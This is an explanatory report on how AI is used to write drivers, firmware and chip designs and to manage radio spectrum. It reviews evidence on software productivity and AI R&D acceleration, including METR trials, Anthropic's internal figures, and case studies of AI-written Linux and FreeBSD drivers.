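# AI in software, chip design and radio spectrum use: how it works, what it speeds up, and what that means for the pace of AI progress

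## How code, chips and radio links are made

Engineers use artificial intelligence (AI) at nearly every layer of a connected device. They use it to write the code that connects programs to hardware, to design the chips, and to decide how a mobile network uses its radio frequencies. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and produce text, write code and circuit descriptions. Search programs try thousands of variants of a design and keep the best. Smaller models trained on measurements control radio equipment. An agent is a model that works through many steps on its own, running tools and reading their results.

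AI models run mostly on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic these models need. Better tools for making code and chips could therefore speed up the development of better AI. The size of the speedup depends on which parts of the work stay as slow as before, so estimating it requires knowing what the work involves.

### From an app to the antenna

A messaging app on an Android phone cannot operate the radio itself. When someone taps "send", the app calls a function in a programming interface, a published list of the requests that an app may make. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Architecture overview*, system services, each with one job, sit below that interface, and a hardware abstraction layer sits below them. This layer is a standard set of functions that each hardware maker fills in for its own parts, so a manufacturer can swap one chip for another without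 changing the upper layers of Android. The kernel, the central part of the operating system, is at the bottom and deals with the hardware directly. Some libraries call the kernel without going through the abstraction layer.

A driver is the part of an operating system that controls one kind of device. The Linux kernel documentation's *t7xx driver for MTK PCIe based T700 5G modem* describes a typical one, for a MediaTek modem that connects a computer to a 5G network. The driver gives other software a network connection and a control channel that follows a standard protocol. A separate program opens that channel, sets up the connection and joins the network. The driver also moves data across the electrical link between computer and modem. It has to allow for the modem's quirks, such as needing a cold reset and a driver reload after switching into one of its maintenance modes. A human or AI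 writing a driver has to know such details about the device, which can't be worked out from knowledge of the programming language alone.

The modem is a small computer with its own memory and firmware (software stored in a device to run it). The firmware has to encode the data and shift it onto the right frequency at exact moments. The antenna then sends the signal to a base station, which is part of the radio access network (RAN), the base stations and software that connect phones to a mobile network. The reply returns by the same route.

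Here, "interface code" means the code that connects programs, devices and people: drivers, firmware, programming interfaces and touchscreen interfaces.

### From a specification to working silicon

A phone's modem, its main processor and the accelerators in a data centre are all made by much the same process. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides that process into thirteen stages, from planning to volume production. The stages up to a working chip can be grouped more coarsely as follows.

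| Stage | Takes in | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Market needs, lessons from earlier chips | Targets and a block diagram |
| RTL design | Block diagram, licensed blocks | Code describing the circuit |
| Verification | That code, the specification | Code with no known serious bugs |
| Synthesis | Verified code, a library of cells, constraints | A list of logic gates and their connections |
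| Placement and routing | Gate list, the factory's design rules | The geometry of every layer |
| Signoff and tape-out | Finished layout | A checked file for the factory |
| Fabrication | That file, blank wafers | The first chips |
| Testing of first silicon | The first chips | Approval for production, or a list of faults |

The targets in a specification mostly concern power, performance and area, which chip designers call PPA. Area matters because a larger chip costs more to make. A faster circuit usually uses more power or takes up more room, so designers have to state how much of one they would trade for another before they can call a design better.

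Register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually written in Verilog or SystemVerilog, describes what a digital circuit does on each tick of its clock. Registers hold bits between ticks, and the logic between them determines what each will hold next. The slowest path through that logic limits the clock speed. If a signal needs 0.2 nanoseconds to get through, the clock can run at 5 gigahertz at most, and that leaves no margin for error. A company rarely writes all of its RTL. Wong and colleagues put the custom share at about 20–30% in most modern designs, with the rest coming from suppliers as finished blocks.

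Verification means showing, before manufacture, that the circuit meets its specification. Engineers mostly do it by simulation. A program feeds the simulated circuit millions of random but legal inputs and compares each output with that of a reference model. For some properties they use formal verification instead, in which a mathematical engine either proves that the property holds for every possible input or finds a counterexample. Formal tools lack the capacity to handle large blocks that move wide streams of data, so engineers use both methods. According to Wong and colleagues, verification can take up to 70% of a project's total effort. Most test cases finish quickly, but the last tenth can keep engineers writing special tests for weeks. When the coverage goals are met, the team freezes the RTL.

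Software engineers can start Linux and debug firmware months before the chip is made by loading the RTL into an emulator, a large array of reprogrammable chips. The emulator imitates the design at around 50 megahertz, roughly a thousand times faster than simulation.

A synthesis tool turns the RTL into gates. As *How a chip is designed* explains, the tool first produces a generic version of the logic and then maps it onto the cells that a particular factory can make. A library for an advanced factory process holds tens of thousands of these cells, many of which perform the same function but differ in size and strength. Since the tool might introduce an error, engineers run an equivalence check, a formal proof that the gates and the RTL compute the same thing. They repeat the check after each later transformation.

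The next step is to lay out the chip. Placement gives each of its millions of cells a position, and routing connects them through a stack of metal layers, as many as 19 in a high-performance AI processor. The programs that do this work, along with those for simulation, synthesis and checking, are called electronic design automation (EDA) tools. They were automating chip design decades before language models existed, and AI does most of its work in this field by calling them. The final checks, known as signoff, confirm that signals arrive on time at every combination of temperature and voltage and that the layout follows the factory's rules, whose manual can exceed a thousand pages.

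Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the factory. A mistake found before then takes time to fix, but correcting the design afterwards also requires a new set of masks, the stencils the factory uses to print each layer. A single advanced set costs tens of millions of dollars. Fabrication takes roughly two to four months. Engineers then put the first chips, called "A0 silicon", on test boards and look for faults. They can work around some faults in firmware, but others require a revised design and another round of fabrication. Wong and colleagues report that A0 rarely goes into production.

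In practice, the stages overlap. A bug found in verification sends engineers back to the RTL, and if the layout makes a signal arrive too late, they may have to revisit decisions made months before.

### Radio spectrum and how well a network uses it

Radio spectrum is the limited range of frequencies that radio equipment can use, measured in hertz, or cycles per second. A phone call, a television channel and a weather radar can all pass through the same air if they use separate frequencies. When two transmitters use the same frequency in the same place at the same time, a receiver may be unable to separate their signals. This is called interference, and it is why spectrum has to be managed.

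The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency that coordinates this management. Its *The World is Wireless* quotes the ITU's convention, which calls radio frequencies "limited natural resources". Elsewhere, the ITU calls them "non-depletable but limited". Using spectrum does not wear it out, but unused time on a frequency cannot be saved for later. Low frequencies travel far and pass through walls but offer little bandwidth, while high frequencies offer plenty of bandwidth over short distances.

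Auction prices give some idea of how scarce spectrum is. In June 2026 the US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), sold 200 licences in three bands totalling 65 megahertz. Seven bidders paid $3.57 billion for them, according to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026). When bidding ended, the FCC (2026) noted that the spectrum had previously been idle. More US auctions are due in 2027 and 2028, according to Blackman's *Spectrum supercycle* (2026), while the British regulator is trying to balance mobile networks and Wi-Fi in the upper part of the 6 gigahertz band.

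An operator that wants to increase capacity can buy more spectrum, build more base stations, or carry more data over the spectrum it already has. Spectral efficiency is the amount of data carried per second for each hertz of bandwidth. A network that moves 300 megabits per second through a 100-megahertz channel has a spectral efficiency of 3 bits per second per hertz. Claude Shannon's 1948 formula gives the maximum for any given level of noise.

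One number for a network can mislead, because conditions differ so much between users. Nokia (2016) summarised the draft targets for 5G, and for the link from base station to phone they included a peak of 30 bits per second per hertz. That figure describes a single phone in ideal conditions. The target for a dense city was an average of 7.8, which counts everything a cell delivers to all its users together. For the user at the fifth percentile, who does worse than 95% of the others, it was 0.225. On a 100-megahertz channel these come to 3 gigabits, 780 megabits and 22.5 megabits per second. So a claim that AI raised spectral efficiency needs to state which of these it raised, and a gain for the average may do nothing for people at the edge of a cell. For scale, Android

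 phones and all other handsets would gain a factor of 1.5 to 2 in peak efficiency from the entire step to 6G, under the targets that the industry association 6G-IA (2025) proposed.

### Why checkable work suits AI

Machines can score code, circuits and radio links. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A simulator shows whether a circuit gave the right outputs, and electronic design automation (EDA) tools estimate its power use, speed and area. A base station can log the data rate a radio link achieves.

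When a tool can score an AI's work automatically, the AI can propose a candidate, get it scored, and use the result to propose a better one. If the tool is fast, this loop can repeat thousands of times. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026) describes most recent chip-design systems this way, with the language model generating candidates and the electronic design automation (EDA) tools enforcing correctness. The same scores can also be used as rewards when training a model.

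Wei generalizes this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, claiming that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks real quality closely, and the score ranks solutions by degree instead of only passing or failing them. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves programs by guessing and checking at large scale. Such a system may fit only the one problem it is working on. That would be a fault in most machine learning, but it hardly matters in engineering, because a company that needs one fast circuit does not care whether the method would have worked on another.

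The "law" is a rule of thumb, and part of the evidence for it is circular. Wei cites the many benchmarks that AI has beaten, but also notes that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. Still, the five properties are a good guide to where problems will arise. A small block of RTL does well on all five, but a whole chip doesn't, because one full round of simulation tests can take thousands of processor-hours. Live radio traffic is noisy, since the data rate may rise because the AI chose better settings or because a crowd went home, and a bad guess drops real calls.

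The problem that most often goes unnoticed is a test that doesn't closely match real quality. Youngman and colleagues cite a finding that 44.2% of AI-generated designs that had passed their simulated tests later failed formal equivalence checking. The tests had covered too little, and a search against a weak test finds designs that pass it whether or not they work. Stricter checks tend to be slower, and the strictest, running a fabricated chip on a test board, takes months. Chips are therefore slow and expensive to check, but they still have a clear standard of success. A comment on *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* stresses this difference and predicts that AI will take over tasks that are only expensive to check much sooner than tasks that lack a clear standard.

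### Three kinds of gain

When a company says AI made its engineering "five times faster", it may mean a task speed-up (how much faster one job gets done), a schedule speed-up (how much sooner the whole project finishes) or a design gain (how much better the product is, however long it took).

Task speed-up, schedule reduction and design gain can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. A company needs 100 weeks to bring a modem chip from specification to production, including ten weeks to write the RTL for the decoder. An AI agent writes it in two weeks, a fivefold task speed-up. But the team cannot start testing the decoder until a neighbouring block is ready, in week six of the original ten. The project therefore finishes four weeks sooner, not eight, which shortens the schedule by 4%. Amdahl's law gives the general arithmetic of such limits. The finished chip also draws 3% less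 power than the engineers' own version would have, a design gain that could not have been predicted from the task speed-up or the schedule reduction.

The company could instead let the agent keep trying decoders for the four weeks before the neighbouring block arrives. The job would then take six weeks instead of two, and the task speed-up would drop from five times to about 1.7 times. The chip would still come out in week 96, but it might use 6% less power.

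## How much faster AI makes software work

Researchers have been measuring task speed-ups in software since 2022. Programmers with an AI assistant needed less than half the usual time in one experiment and 19% more time than usual in another. The studies used different tools on different kinds of work and measured different outcomes. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the literature and found 187 markers of productivity and related outcomes. A single study typically uses five of them, so two studies can both report on "productivity" without sharing any measure.

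### Controlled trials

A randomised trial is the strongest design because chance decides which developers use AI, or which tasks they use it for. Without randomisation, the keenest or most skilled developers might be the ones who use AI, and their results would make the tool look more effective than it is.

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types. In 2022 they recruited 95 freelancers, gave Copilot to a random 45 of them, and asked everyone to write a small web server in JavaScript. They timed each freelancer until the server passed twelve automatic tests. Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, so the Copilot group took 55.8% less time, or worked about 2.3 times as fast. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval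 for the time reduction (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) was wide, from 21% to 89%.

The task suited Copilot because it was short and self-contained, the participants could see the tests, and programmers have published a great deal of similar code. Peng and colleagues did not measure the quality of the participants' code. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot.

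Researchers then studied everyday work in three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Most of that gain went to junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). The number of finished tasks is an imperfect measure, though, because a developer can split one job into three and appear three times as productive.

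METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, got around this by having developers define each task before chance decided whether they could use AI on it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large and old, with 1.1 million lines of code on average. The developers brought 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features of up to two hours each. A simulated coin flip allowed AI on 136 of them and ruled it out on 110. The measure was the percentage change in time:

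S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

After adjustment for difficulty, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and those in machine learning 38%.

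Screen recordings gave some idea of where the time went. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time typing code and looking things up, and instead wrote prompts, waited for answers and read them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five, including the developers' own familiarity with the code and the AI's lack of unwritten knowledge about the project. They call this part of the analysis speculative because 16 people are too few to separate one cause from another.

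On the tasks with AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast. They also took 19% longer, so lines per hour actually worked rose by roughly 24%. Counting only lines would therefore have shown a productivity gain even though the work took longer, which matters for every later measure that counts code.

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools. METR (2026) gives results for more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

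METR considers these numbers unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Random assignment gives a fair comparison only for the tasks that enter the experiment, and the missing tasks were probably the ones on which AI helped most. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, but it cannot tell from its data how much larger.

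METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off. Some participants ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, and then struggled to say how long either had taken. One participant completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure.

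METR's second trial appears to be the newest randomised trial of developers doing their own work. METR has proposed shorter and better-paid trials, or trials in which everyone does the same assigned tasks. Assigned tasks would reduce the selection problem, but they would also make the work somewhat artificial, as it was in the Copilot experiment.

### How far the old trials still apply

The tools have changed a lot since early 2025. The developers in METR's first trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, an AI code editor. *When AI builds itself*, published by Claude's maker, Anthropic, reports that 3.7 Sonnet could manage software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and that a model released a year later could manage 12-hour tasks. Becker and colleagues expected that more reliable models could speed up the same developers on the same projects. One of the 16 developers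 warned in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later. The same developer had kept important and daunting tasks out of the trial for fear of having to do them without AI, so the selection problem already affected the first trial.

These are good reasons not to use the 19% slowdown as an estimate for the tools of late 2026, but they don't provide a new estimate. The second trial suggests a speed-up, though its intervals are wide and its sample is skewed. Experts who know a large codebase well are still probably the people AI helps least, since they already have knowledge that the model has to be given or find.

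The finding about self-reports has held up better. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's effect on their speed by about 39 percentage points, and a stronger model does not make people better at judging how long a task would have taken without it. People can also underestimate the effect. Participants in Peng and colleagues' study guessed that Copilot raised their productivity by 35%, well below the measured gain. Correcting every survey downwards by a fixed amount would therefore be a mistake.

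### From written code to released software

Trials that time single tasks measure how much faster people finish those tasks, but they don't show whether a company releases more software. Researchers have mostly studied that by observing firms.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task tracker entries and calendar appointments. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare the change at a firm that had just adopted it with the change over the same period at firms that had not. This is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, because a firm might adopt AI just as it is speeding up for some other reason, but it covers far more people, working on real products.

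Researchers found that coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain reached software output. With agents, the obstacle was code review, in which a second developer reads a change before it is added to the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* also reports that developers with AI write much more code, but that the increase in released software is smaller.

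The arithmetic is similar to that of the modem chip. Suppose a change takes ten hours, four for writing the code and six for reviewing it, testing it and integrating it with the rest of the program. An agent cuts the writing to one hour, but the reviewer needs an extra hour to read unfamiliar code. Writing is now four times as fast, but the whole change still takes eight hours, a speed-up of 1.25.

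AI can also do some of the reviewing. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read proposed changes to its code. The company tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

### Time horizons

METR also measures what models can do without a person's help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which the model's success rate is 50%.

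In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks whose answers METR can check.

Individual time-horizon estimates are less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's earlier set had few very long tasks, and that METR had estimated the human time for many of them instead of measuring it. One model's horizon of about 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful,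 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A 27-hour time horizon does not mean that an engineer saves 27 hours. Suppose a task would take an engineer 27 hours by hand and an agent has an even chance of completing it. The engineer spends one hour describing the task and three hours checking the result, then does the work by hand if the agent has failed. On average this takes

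1 + 3 + (0.5 × 27) = 17.5 hours,

which is a speed-up of about 1.5. If checking takes ten hours, the speed-up falls to 1.1. If checking takes three hours and the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the speed-up rises to 2.9. The time horizon fixes only one of these quantities, the chance of success at a given length. The example also leaves out second attempts and agents working in parallel, both of which would help.

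Growth in time horizons is still good evidence that models can take on larger pieces of work. An engineer who can hand over a day's task steps in less often than one who hands over twenty small ones. The time this saves depends on how long the engineer spends describing the work and checking it, which METR's measure leaves out.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

The largest numbers in this field come from Anthropic's own records. In an October 2026 securities filing, covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), the company reported that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

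The 90% figure shows who wrote the code. It may not count the work of an engineer who spends a day specifying, correcting and approving a change. A company could reach 90% while working at its old pace or at ten times that pace.

The 45-fold figure measures the volume of code, and lines of code are a poor measure of progress. When Anthropic reported an eightfold increase for the second quarter of 2026, it called that figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". If the two figures count code the same way, code per engineer then grew more than fivefold in a single quarter, and it is hard to believe that useful output grew as much.

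Some of the extra code may just be longer code, as in METR's first trial. Some of it does jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned an engineer to them for that long, so they were probably worth less than four years of an engineer's time.

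Even if every line were as valuable as before, research needs more than code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used a standard economic model to estimate how much more a researcher achieves with eight times the code. Let C be the amount of code and N the amount of everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting them. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the simplest version of the model gives

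output = C^0.5 × N^0.5

With eight times the code and no change in N, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, although others at METR disagree.

The same formula gives about 6.7 for 45 times the code, but this result is much less secure. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. The simple formula sets this elasticity at 1. In the general version of Kwa's model, eight times the code gives about 2.7 if the elasticity is 0.5 and 2.9 if it is 2, which is a small difference. With 45 times the code, the results are 3.7 and 12. The simple formula's 6.7 also drops to 4.7 if half of the new lines are padding.

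Staff estimates of the speedup are inconclusive. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the earlier staff survey cited there provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

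Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" when it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share of work Claude led had been under 1% in February. In August, Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

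Unlike the code counts, this covers research as well as coding. Its main weakness is that Claude both gathered the evidence and graded it. It also describes how people and AI divide the work, not how fast the work goes. If the 26% had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, and nothing else changed, the company would work about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The actual effect could be smaller, since supervision takes time, or larger, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

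METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring progress itself. After eleven weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees, METR staff estimate that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the comparison period is March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration.

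A doubling would be a very large effect for a whole company, though it is far below 45. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different ways of analysing the benchmarks. METR had further evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

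## Drivers, firmware and other interface code

AI tools took on user-interface and programming-interface code early because most of it, like the web server in the Copilot trial, needs no special hardware. Programmers have also published huge numbers of forms, menus and request handlers for models to learn from, developers can see at once whether a form works, and a mistake rarely does lasting damage.

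Writing drivers and firmware is harder to automate because the code controls a physical device, and the manufacturer may not have published how that device behaves. Most drivers also run inside the kernel, where one bad memory access can crash the whole computer.

### From a datasheet to a working driver

The best starting point for a driver is the device's datasheet. It lists the registers (the numbered locations through which software sends commands and reads the device's status) and gives the order and timing of those commands. If no datasheet is public, a driver for another operating system can take its place.

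Zephyr is an operating system for small embedded devices. In a talk for its developers, Cabé (2026) recommended giving the model the datasheet, pointing it to a similar existing Zephyr driver, and telling it to reuse code from that driver. Much of a Zephyr driver is boilerplate, such as register names, configuration files and start-up code. People make copy-and-paste errors in this boilerplate, and a model with a good example can produce most of it.

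An agent can go through the whole job in a loop:

1. Read the datasheet or existing driver and write a specification, which people or other models can check before any code exists.
2. Write the driver from the specification.
3. Compile it. The compiler rejects, for example, calls to kernel functions that the model has made up.
4. Load it into a running kernel and see whether it starts.
5. Test it on the device, or on an emulator, which is a program that imitates hardware.
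6. Give any error messages to the model, repair the code and compile again.

Compiling and loading are easy to automate. Testing is harder, since the agent needs either the device itself or a faithful imitation of it.

### Updating drivers when Linux changes

Much of the work on drivers is upkeep. Linux developers often change the kernel's internal functions and don't promise to keep the old ones. For example, they replaced `ida_simple_get`, a function that hands out unused ID numbers, with `ida_alloc`, which takes fewer arguments, so every driver that used the old function needed an edit. Driver code made up 42% to 75% of the lines modified in each kernel release from 5.11 to 6.10, according to *LLM-Driven Kernel Evolution* (Kharlamova, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

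Kharlamova and colleagues collected updates of this kind in a benchmark called DriveBench. They searched Linux's history for driver changes that seemed to respond to a change in the kernel, and used language models to narrow them down to 612 candidates. They validated 235 of these, covering kernel versions 5.10 to 6.10. Each case contains the old driver, the kernel change that affected it, the developers' own fix, and scripts for rebuilding and testing the result.

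Their system for making the updates automatically is called AutoDriver. Given a driver D and a new kernel K′, it looks for a patch P that meets two conditions:

build(D + P | K′) = success

run(D + P | K′) satisfies Φ_func and Φ_sec

The patched driver has to compile with the new kernel, behave as it did before (Φ_func) and follow the kernel's security rules (Φ_sec). A code-analysis tool first finds the parts of the driver that the kernel change affects, so the model reads only those. The model writes a patch, and AutoDriver tries to compile it and adds any compiler errors to the next prompt. Most successful patches needed three to five rounds. Drivers that compile then go through a start-up test in QEMU, an emulator that imitates a whole computer.

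In Kharlamova and colleagues' main result, patches compiled in 31 of 55 cases (56.4%). In a larger comparison with 113 patches, 50 compiled for DeepSeek and 25 for ChatGPT. Simple updates to a single file succeeded more than 60% of the time, while removals that affected several files succeeded less than 40%. DeepSeek perfectly matched the structure of the developers' own fix in ten cases, all of which called for swapping one function for a direct equivalent.

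These rates mostly concern the first condition. The drivers that compiled generally started up and shut down correctly in QEMU, but for drivers that depend on particular hardware, Kharlamova and colleagues replaced this test with an analysis of the code. AutoDriver could also compare a patch with the developers' fix and reject it before compiling if the two were too different. A maintainer facing a new kernel change has no such fix to compare against, so the success rate could differ in practice. The models date from 2025 or earlier, though, and newer ones would probably do better.

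### Virtual devices for testing

QEMU can test a driver properly only if someone has written a virtual version of its device, and writing one by hand for every device would take far too long. *Bridging Kernel Drivers and Virtual Device Models with LLM-Powered Automation* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents DevGen, a tool that uses language models to write them instead. DevGen analyses a driver's source code to find what the driver reads from and writes to its device. It then prompts a model step by step to write a matching virtual device, compiles and runs the result, and uses any errors to repair it. DevGen also keeps a library of common mistakes and their fixes, and adds the relevant ones to the repair prompt.

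Wang and colleagues tried DevGen on 50 drivers from Linux 6.18 and got usable virtual devices for 44. They then tested those drivers by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of partly random inputs to make it fail. In 24% of the drivers, the tests reached significantly more of the code than before. The tests also caused seven previously unknown crashes, one of which received an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

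Testing with DevGen's virtual devices is a good way to find crashes, but it can't show that a driver works with the real chip, because DevGen builds the virtual device from the driver. If the driver's author misread the datasheet and used the wrong register, the virtual device will probably use the same one, and the driver will pass.

### New drivers in 2026

*Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reports on a June 2025 talk by the kernel developer Sasha Levin about using language models on Linux. Levin said they were very good at small, well-defined tasks but could not write a new device driver. He showed a patch in Linux 6.15, written entirely by a model, that moved some code from one kind of lookup table to another. The old code gave the table's size as 128, while the new kind needed the exponent, 7, since 2^7 = 128. The model converted the size and removed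 a calculation that was no longer necessary.

Less than a year later, Vladimir Varankin had AI agents write a Wi-Fi driver. He wanted to run FreeBSD, another open-source operating system, on a 2016 MacBook Pro, but the laptop's Broadcom Wi-Fi chip did not work with it. *How AI Helped One Developer Build a MacBook WiFi Driver for FreeBSD*, by sk, describes the process. Varankin first asked Claude to adapt brcmfmac, Linux's driver for the chip, using a compatibility layer, but the result kept crashing the system. He then had an agent read the Linux driver and write an 11-chapter specification of how the chip works. Other models checked the specification against the Linux source, and a separate agent wrote a new driver from it.

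That agent could log in to a virtual machine to build, load and test each version. Restarting the machine after a crash took only a few seconds. Varankin also had the agent record its main design decisions in a file so that later sessions would follow them.

The driver finds and connects to networks on both the 2.4 and 5 gigahertz bands, but it is not fully stable. In *Rebuilding brcmfmac Wi-Fi driver with the help of AI*, Varankin (2026) told FreeBSD's developers that he was not proposing to include it in the system and did not think AI could yet write something reliable in one go. He still called AI tools a potential "huge multiplier" for building, testing and reviewing complex code.

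FreeBSD developer Zeeb (2026) recalled in *porting bwfm from N/OBSD* that at least three or four people had already started adapting a driver for these chips by hand from two related operating systems, and that all of them "went silent". Zeeb's own team had a version of the Linux driver that compiled and could load the chip's firmware, but it lacked a layer it needed to run. So the obstacle may have been volunteers' lack of time more than the difficulty of the code.

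Jihong Min's prom21-xhci driver, from May 2026, is a smaller case in which nobody had a finished driver to copy. It reads a temperature sensor in the USB controller of AMD's Promontory 21 motherboard chips. Some online discussions had pointed to it as a new Linux driver with an AI tag, so Min (2026) wrote to the kernel mailing list to explain who had done what. Min had found the right registers by experiment, assumed a linear relationship between the raw number and the temperature, and compared the results with an existing monitoring program. Min's first version gives the formula as

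temperature in °C = 0.9066 × raw value − 78.624

A raw value of 150 would therefore mean about 57°C.

Min also wrote the first code that read the sensor. AI helped with test scripts and with fitting the driver into Linux's existing USB code. Min relied on AI extensively when reviewers asked for a different structure, based on a part of the kernel that Min had never used. The seventh version had 532 lines in 11 files. The kernel's documentation now has a page for the driver, *Kernel driver prom21-xhci*.

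AI can also tidy up drivers that already work. Gert Wollny used GitHub Copilot in 59 changes to the R600 driver, which serves AMD graphics cards first sold between 2007 and about 2010. Klotz's *Linux developers are using AI vibe coding to keep vintage AMD GPUs* describes these changes as kernel work by "vibe coding", in which people let AI write code that they don't understand in detail. A reader objected that Wollny is an experienced developer and that the code belongs to Mesa, a graphics library outside the kernel. The changes were meant to make the code cleaner without altering what it does, so the new version can be tested by comparing its output with the old version's.

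Levin's claim was too pessimistic if "a new driver" includes a driver for a device that already has one on another operating system. The claim is more plausible for hardware that nobody has described. The agents that wrote the Wi-Fi driver had a complete Linux driver to read, whereas Min had to study the chip first. None of the three developers compared how long the work took with and without AI, so these cases don't provide a figure for task speed-up.

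### Faults that show up on real hardware

A model that has read every public document about a chip can still be wrong about it. Min's driver initially listed one device ID for the USB controller. Yaroslav Isakov then tested the driver on another motherboard and found a controller with a different ID, which Min added. Testing on Min's own computer could not have revealed the second ID.

Timing causes subtler problems. To read the Promontory sensor, the driver selects a value by writing to one register, then reads it from a second. If the computer's firmware uses the same registers between those two steps, the driver may read the wrong value. Min prevented the driver's own readings from interfering with each other, but the driver does not coordinate with the firmware. The fault might appear once in a million readings, or only on one manufacturer's boards.

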